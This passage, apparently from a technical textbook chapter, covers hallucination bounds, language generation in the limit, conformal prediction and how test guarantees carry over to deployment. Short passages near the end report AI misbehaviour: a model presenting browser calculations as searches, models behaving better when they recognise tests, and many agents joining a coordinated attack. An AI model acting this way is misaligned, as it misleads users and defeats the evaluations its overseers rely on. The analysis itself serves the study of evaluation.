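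The other condition is that the set of valid outputs has a simple shape, with VC dimension at most D. The learner first fits a generator without regard to validity. It then has the oracle label some of the generator's outputs, trains a classifier on the labels and uses it as a filter. This takes about D ln(1/ε₂)/ε₂ queries, ignoring constant factors, provided that every generator that fits well produces valid outputs a reasonable share of the time. For boxes with ten features, D is 20, so ε₂ = 0.01 gives about 9,200 queries. This filter learns from both valid and invalid outputs, unlike the earlier box, which was drawn around good examples only.

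### Facts that appear once in the training data

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict a large body of text without an oracle. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that good prediction alone leads to a minimum rate of false statements. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

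The theorem applies to calibrated models. A model is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives probability z, the average probability under the true distribution is also z. Suppose a training set has a million statements, of which 200,000 appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next statement from the same source is new is about 200,000/1,000,000, or 0.2. A model that gave unseen statements no probability would therefore be badly calibrated. A calibrated model gives them about 0.2 in total, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of the 0.2 goes to false statements because they are far more numerous.

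With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact bound is

P(false statement) ≥ m − c − 3ρ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here m is the share of training statements that appear once (the monofact rate), c is the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, ρ is the ratio of true to false statements among plausible ones, and n is the number of training statements. For a calibrated model (c = 0) with m = 0.2, n = 1,000,000, ρ = 0.00001 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0006 − 0.0054 = 0.194.

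The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that, given those data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The bound also depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunch posts it generates. Titles of research articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't predict that a model will invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for those errors, such as limited model capacity. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

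### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, obtain a similar limit from a more general argument: a model that can't recognize valid outputs can't reliably generate them. Take a test in which half the examples come from the training distribution p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from the set E of all plausible errors. Any generator can sit this test by calling an output valid when its own probability for that output is above 1/|E|. If it misclassifies a share e of the examples, then

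P(generating an error) ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − κ,

where V is the set of valid outputs, and κ is the difference between the probabilities that p and the generator give to the outputs above the threshold.

The proof starts by writing 2e as the sum of two quantities, the share of E above the threshold and the probability under p of a valid output below it. The generator gives every error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the total probability of these errors is at least their share of E. The generator gives the outputs below the threshold the same total probability as p does, to within κ. Each valid output below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and errors account for the rest.

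If a generator misclassifies 10 percent of the examples, there are 1,000 possible errors for every valid output, and κ = 0.02, then it generates errors at least 17.9 percent of the time. Pretraining tends to make κ small because, when κ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the fit to the training data.

Some causes of misclassification can be fixed. A trigram model can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", the model must err at least half the time. A model with a longer memory doesn't have this problem, but it still can't classify arbitrary facts that are missing from its training data.

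For those facts, the argument leads to a version of the Kalai–Vempala bound that includes prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. Let m now be the share of the N training examples whose question appears just once with an answer. With 99 percent confidence, the error rate is at least

m − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − κ,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If m = 0.2 and κ = 0, the bound is 0.077 for a million training examples and 0.189 for a billion. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most m + 13/√N, so with enough data the bound can't be improved much.

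### How a model can avoid the limit

None of this makes errors inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, and the inequality still holds because κ is large. The abstention methods described earlier also move a model away from its training distribution, with the drawback that it refuses some prompts.

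Benchmarks put models that abstain at an unnecessary disadvantage. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points from answering, so it would do better to abstain and score 0.

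Giving up calibration is not enough by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If the training data are all true, every false statement is an innovation. They prove that the reverse is nearly true as well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(false statement) ≥ (innovation rate) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)),

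where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen ones. If K/|U| is 0.00001 and δ is 0.05, at least 99.98 percent of the probability that the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula, so miscalibration helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements.

A model that only repeats its training data misses almost no true statements about arbitrary facts, since nearly all its new statements about them would have been false. But it also can't state true facts that the theorem doesn't cover, such as the sum of two numbers when that sum isn't in the data. To answer such questions without making up arbitrary facts, a model would need to recognize which questions it can work out and which it can't.

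Das and Srivastava note that truth has an unusual meaning in this framework. A statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training data could have produced it, so a true statement that nobody would write counts as a hallucination.

### Experiments on repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the Kalai–Vempala relation on data with a controlled monofact rate. They trained bigram models, which pick each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of invented records rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The models were miscalibrated, and more so at higher monofact rates. If the theorem's assumptions hold here, miscalibration must have been at least about 0.45 when the monofact rate was 100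 percent.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In some bigram tests, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 records halved the rate of invention. They also fine-tuned larger models on synthetic biographies. For T5-small at a monofact rate of 28 percent, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucinations by about 40 percent. When asked for specific facts, the model stayed about as accurate as it was before the repetition began, while a model trained normally kept improving.

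The effect of repetition depended on its timing and on the model. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. In the T5 models, early repetition did not change the final rate. Under the theorem, a miscalibrated model can make fewer false statements but won't necessarily do so. Das and Srivastava's result suggests that repetition helps only when it discourages new statements. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

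Das and Srivastava ran a smaller experiment with models that choose each word based on up to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They judged by hand whether each of about 900 generated texts could be a review, and had four language models do the same. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. This is weak evidence about modern chatbots, because large models routinely write new sentences that make sense, which such simple models rarely do.

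### Generating valid strings in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models generation without probability. A language here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a target language from a known list of candidates, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. After every step, the generator must output a string it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some step t* onward, all its outputs belong to the target.

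Their theorem is that one generator can succeed for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. This is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that a learner with the same information usually cannot identify the target language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes that identification fails even for the regular languages, a simple and well-studied family.

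A small example shows why generating a valid output is easier than identifying the target. Let the candidates be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and suppose the adversary has revealed 12 and 18. The target could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. The number 24 belongs to all four, so the generator can output it without knowing which one is the target.

This generator has less help than the learner in Hanneke and colleagues' model. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate language but, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out, not whether it belongs to the target. The generator still makes no errors after some step t*, but the theorem doesn't specify t*, which may depend on the target and on the order of the examples. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) describes a stricter notion,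 uniform generation, which requires a single t* that works for every target and every order. The basic version gives no sample size, ε or δ, and a user can't tell whether t* has passed, so it is not a PAC guarantee.

The theorem also doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's result. If there are infinitely many people, the possible assignments of birthdays to them form an uncountable set, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. Whatever date a generator guesses for somebody new, some assignment makes it wrong. A generator in this model also doesn't have to be calibrated, and it can stay valid by using only a small part of the target.

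### Validity and breadth

The measure of breadth determines how much of the target a valid generator must give up. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the target contains all strings. A generator that outputs only even-length strings meets the definition of success but misses every odd-length string.

*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth by lower density, which is roughly the lowest long-run share of the target that the generator covers as one counts through the target in order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has zero density on some targets. A later algorithm guarantees a density of one half for every countable list, which is the most any algorithm can guarantee. A generator can therefore avoid all errors after t* and still be fairly broad by this measure.

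This measure of breadth counts a string fully even if the generator produces it very late. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires breadth to be timely, and finds strong impossibility results for generators whose outputs must also stay valid. Timely breadth becomes possible again if some hallucination is allowed. The generator can keep its hallucinations sparse but can't eliminate them.

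*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of density and hallucination rate, there is some collection of languages for which a generator can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. For some collections, however, allowing a higher hallucination rate does not increase the achievable density, and whether it does for any others is an open question.

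## From a certified average to actual use

Suppose a developer has tested a generator and can state with 95 percent confidence that its average failure probability R is at most ε. Its users, however, want to know whether it will fail on their own prompt, whether it will still work next month, and whether it can handle a million requests without a serious failure. Extending the certificate to any of these questions either weakens the bound or requires a new assumption.

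### From the average to one prompt

An average limits how many prompts can be bad. If a share s of prompts each fail with probability at least a, those prompts alone contribute at least s × a to R. So s is at most R/a, or

P( r(X) ≥ a ) ≤ R / a,

which is Markov's inequality. With R = 0.1, up to 20 percent of prompts can fail at least half the time. A generator that fails half the time on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest reaches this limit exactly. The inequality gives no help in finding the bad prompts.

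Marginal guarantees from conformal prediction have the same weakness. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. A conditional guarantee would require each patient's range to have a 95 percent chance of being right, given everything the doctor knows about that patient.

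No method can usefully guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose the hospital that routes messages to 20 departments has a method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for every message, whatever the distribution. Let x be a message that occurs once in a million messages, and let y be any department. A second hospital could be identical except that y is always the right department for x. A calibration set of 1,000 messages contains x with probability below 0.001, so the two hospitals' calibration data nearly always look alike. The set for x must include y with probability at least 0.9 in the second hospital, and therefore at least 0.899 in the first. The same argument applies to all 20 departments, so the first hospital's set for x contains about 18 of them on average.

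In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proves the limiting case, where x has probability zero, as an exact measurement on a continuous scale does. Each possible label must then be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer is a number, the set must have infinite length with at least that probability. Vovk notes an exception for inputs that recur, because a developer can calibrate on earlier examples of the same input. Few prompts recur often enough, since the method needs nine examples at α = 0.1, and collecting nine examples of a one-in-a-million prompt would take about nine million calibration prompts.

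Failure counts have the same limitation. Tests on sampled prompts can't rule out a rare prompt on which the generator always fails, so without further assumptions a valid upper bound on r_max is nearly always 1. A developer could instead sample repeatedly on the user's own prompt, but each question would then need thousands of outputs and a checker.

### Guarantees for groups of prompts

Barber and colleagues consider a weaker goal of 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least 10 percent of patients. An ordinary guarantee of 99.5 percent coverage is enough, because even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. They prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution when the groups can be anything. The same division works for a tested generator. If R ≤ 0.001, the failure rate is at most 0.01 in any group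 with a tenth of the traffic and at most 0.1 in any group with a hundredth.

Developers can obtain a separate guarantee for each group that they name in advance. Vovk shows that the rank argument holds within each category if each category's threshold is set from its own examples. This requires more data. Certifying a failure rate of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 clean tests for one population, but 528 in each of ten groups if all ten bounds are to hold together at that confidence. Each guarantee is still an average over its group, such as all medical questions.

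Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, try to adapt to each prompt without defining groups of prompts. Like Mohri and Hashimoto, they delete claims whose uncertainty is above a threshold. They first train a small neural network to predict, from a numerical summary of the prompt, how high a threshold is usually safe for similar prompts. They then divide each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and calibrate one threshold for the ratios.

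They compared four methods on 300 answers in each of eight categories, such as biographies and landmarks. One method, published in 2024 by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, improves the claim scores and calibrates over groups named in advance. The target was for 80 percent of the filtered answers to contain no false claim. The table gives the lowest and highest category averages, in percent, followed by the average distance from the target in percentage points.

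| Method | Uses the category | Mistral 7B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all prompts | No | 73.3–85.6 / 3.60 | 65.1–87.7 / 6.45 |
| Adaptive method | No | 79.0–81.5 / 0.87 | 77.7–81.4 / 0.85 |
| Separate threshold per category | Yes | 79.7–80.8 / 0.33 | 79.3–81.0 / 0.50 |
| Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | Yes | 80.5–82.4 / 1.63 | 81.2–82.8 / 2.12 |

The adaptive method comes close to separate calibration without being given the category. But its theorem covers only the average over all prompts and holds however badly the network predicts, so the better balance between categories is an experimental finding that the theorem does not guarantee. The figures are averages over 100 random splits, and coverage varied more from split to split with the adaptive method than with the single threshold. On Mistral's answers, each method removed about 82 percent of the correct claims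 and left fewer than four claims per answer.

Another approach is to bound the share of inputs with poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, starts from Markov's inequality. If marginal coverage is 95 percent, at least 90 percent of inputs have coverage of 0.5 or more. Colombo then tightens this using V, the variance of coverage across inputs. For at least a share 1 − δ of inputs,

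coverage ≥ 1 − α − √( V(1 − δ)/δ ).

With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 0.01, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.65. This value of V is typical in Colombo's experiments on four standard datasets.

V has to be calculated from estimates of the coverage at each input. Colombo's theorem allows for errors in these estimates if they have a known limit, but the allowance is so large that a limit of 0.05 puts the bound in this example below zero. Colombo estimates coverage by averaging over a handful of neighbouring inputs, and nobody can guarantee an accuracy of 0.05 that way without assuming that similar inputs have similar coverage. The variance is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for certifying one.

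### From test prompts to new ones

Let D be the distribution of test prompts and D′ the distribution of the prompts that users send later. If the generator itself stays the same, its failure rate R′ in use satisfies

R′ − R = Σ [D′(x) − D(x)] r(x), summed over all prompts x.

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the generator always fails on prompts that have become more common and never on the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of prompts. This gives the distance bound:

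R′ ≤ R + TV.

If no prompt becomes more than w times likelier, then D′(x) ≤ w·D(x) for every x, and multiplying by r(x) and adding up gives the ratio bound:

R′ ≤ w·R.

In the earlier example of a generator with ten bad prompts among 1,000, the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.05 when those ten grow from 1 percent of the traffic to half of it. The distance is 0.49, so the distance bound is 0.001 + 0.49 = 0.491. Each bad prompt becomes 50 times as likely, so the ratio bound is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, which equals the actual failure rate.

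The ratio bound fails when users send prompts that the test could never have drawn, because w is then infinite. If such prompts make up a share η of the new traffic, and every other prompt is at most w times as likely in that traffic as in the test, then R′ is at most w·R + η. With R = 0.001, w = 2 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.012, of which 0.01 comes from the prompts the test could not have drawn.

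A developer can't easily measure TV or w for text. Almost every long prompt is unique, so even two batches from the same distribution have few prompts in common. Training a classifier to tell spring's prompts from autumn's can put a lower bound on TV, but TV may still be large if the classifier fails.

### A threshold moved to another task

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured the effect of changing the task. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from two sets, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions, giving 22 pairs of model and task. A system that uses such a model answers if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person.

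For each pair, Shen used 200 questions to look for a threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the conditional error rate met the target, with a correction for trying several thresholds. At a target of 20 percent, three pairs received a certificate:

| Model and task | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
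| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a target of 10 percent, no pair did, although the best model's error rate on ARC-Challenge was about 8 percent. The calibration set was too small. After correcting for about 20 thresholds, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most 8 errors, but an error rate of 8 percent means about 16. The stated confidence was also a weak signal. Its median was at least 80 for every pair, and even at best it separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

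Shen then took thresholds chosen for a 20 percent error rate on ARC-Challenge and applied them to TruthfulQA:

| Model | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Every model missed the target, by up to 30.6 percentage points. Three of the five had no certified threshold even on ARC-Challenge, so their thresholds had only looked good on the calibration questions. Still, most of the overshoot comes from TruthfulQA being harder. Llama3.1-8B gets 49 percent of all TruthfulQA questions wrong, compared with 24 percent of all ARC-Challenge questions. Rescaling the confidence scores separately for each task reduced Gemma3-12B's overshoot from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 35 percent of the questions. Rescaling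 did not reduce Llama3.1-8B's overshoot.

Shen also found a flaw in the test data that could make a perfect score misleading. In the version of TruthfulQA that the study first used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always picked the first option would have passed every trial, and the usual calculation would have put its failure probability below 0.004. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program was right 24.8 percent of the time.

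### Replaying real conversations

Taking test prompts from recent use is one way to keep them close to future ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they compared the predicted rates with the rates in real traffic.

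OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts. (These cases cover only the categories that both methods measure.)

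A forecast that simply reused the previous model's rates was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower error than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error, on the scoring rule fixed in advance, was no lower. It did better where the rate had changed a lot, with a lower error in 8 of those 11 categories. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but the correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In their published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation and the previous model's rates both have a correlation of just under 0.9 with the actual rates.

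The worst error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The change in prompts between the two models would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging evidence about shift between successive versions of one chatbot, but it doesn't bound w, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on it when a model gains new abilities. The study also excluded business customers, programmers' direct access and conversations with attached files.

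Prompts from real use also have the advantage of looking less like tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its failure rate on recognizable prompts doesn't carry over to the prompts users send.

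Replaying conversations is still ordinary sampling, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that their audit of about 700,000 conversations would find any new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic that occurs more than about once in 35,000. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one that appears ten times or more.

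### Prompts chosen by an attacker

All of this assumes that users don't look for bad prompts. A prompt x contributes D(x)·r(x) to the average, so the average guarantees only that r(x) is at most R/D(x). If a particular wording has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up in ordinary traffic, R can be one in a million even if the generator fails on that wording every time. If an attacker finds that wording and sends nothing else, the distance between D and D′ is almost 1 and w is a billion, so both bounds are vacuous.

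Rewording a request can raise its failure probability from about one in a million to 0.19, as in Angell and colleagues' tests, so an attacker can easily find a wording that makes the model fail. Forecasts from extreme values don't help against an attacker, because they assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. OpenAI therefore describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. Adversarial testing finds bad prompts but can't show that none remain. An upper bound that holds against an attacker has to cover every prompt, as the comparison with a trusted model does.

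### From one use to many

If each of m uses fails with probability at most ε, the union bound gives

P( at least one failure ) ≤ m·ε,

whether or not the uses are independent. With ε = 10^−6 and a million uses, this is 1, which is vacuous. For independent uses that each fail with probability 10^−6, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent, as in the earlier example of a million queries a day.

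To hold that chance to 5 percent, ε must be at most 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10^−8. Certifying this at 95 percent confidence takes ln 20 / (5 × 10^−8), or about 60 million tests without a failure. The ratio is the same at any scale, so a developer needs about 60 clean tests for every planned use:

| Planned uses | Failure probability needed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 60,000 |
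| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 60 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000000005 | 60 billion |

A guarantee with a single probability is cheaper. If the n tests and the m later uses are exchangeable, the chance that all the tests pass and a later use fails is at most

m / (n + m).

To see why, suppose exactly one of the n + m trials fails. Each trial is equally likely to be the one that fails, so the failure falls among the later uses with probability m/(n + m). If several trials fail, the chance that all the failures fall there is smaller. Keeping this chance to 5 percent takes 19 clean tests per use, or 19 million for a million uses. But the 5 percent, like the single probability in standard conformal prediction, is a probability over the tests and the later uses together, not the chance of a later failure given that the tests were clean.

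### Failures that happen together

Correlation can make failures occur in clusters, but it doesn't change their expected number. Suppose a company uses a generator a million times, each use has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the uses fall into groups that either all fail or all succeed. The uses in a group might share a prompt or rely on the same document, which contains an error.

| Uses per group | Chance of any failure | Failures in each bad group |
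|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the expected number of failures is one. Testing one use at a time gives the same results in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a company that will probably see a few isolated mistakes from one with a small chance of a thousand at once. If a person can correct isolated mistakes but not a thousand simultaneous ones, the larger groups are more dangerous, even though they reduce the chance of having any failures at all.

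Correlation also weakens the case for having one generator check another. Suppose one copy writes a program, a second copy reviews it, and each fails with probability 0.001. A bad program gets through with probability 10^−6 if the failures are independent, but the probability can be as high as 0.001 if both copies have the same blind spot. Separate certificates for the writer and the reviewer support only the 0.001 bound, since the probability that both fail can't exceed either copy's own failure probability.

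AI agents that exchange messages can also influence each other. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack the month before. A test of one agent alone leaves out the messages other agents would send it, so the test prompts come from a different distribution than the prompts the agent receives in a group.

The sound approach is to treat a run of the whole group as one trial, just as a tester can treat all the outputs on one prompt as one trial. If 299 independent runs contain no failure, then with 95 percent confidence the probability that a run contains any failure is at most 0.01, however correlated the agents are. For a group of 1,200 agents, 299 runs require almost 360,000 agent sessions.
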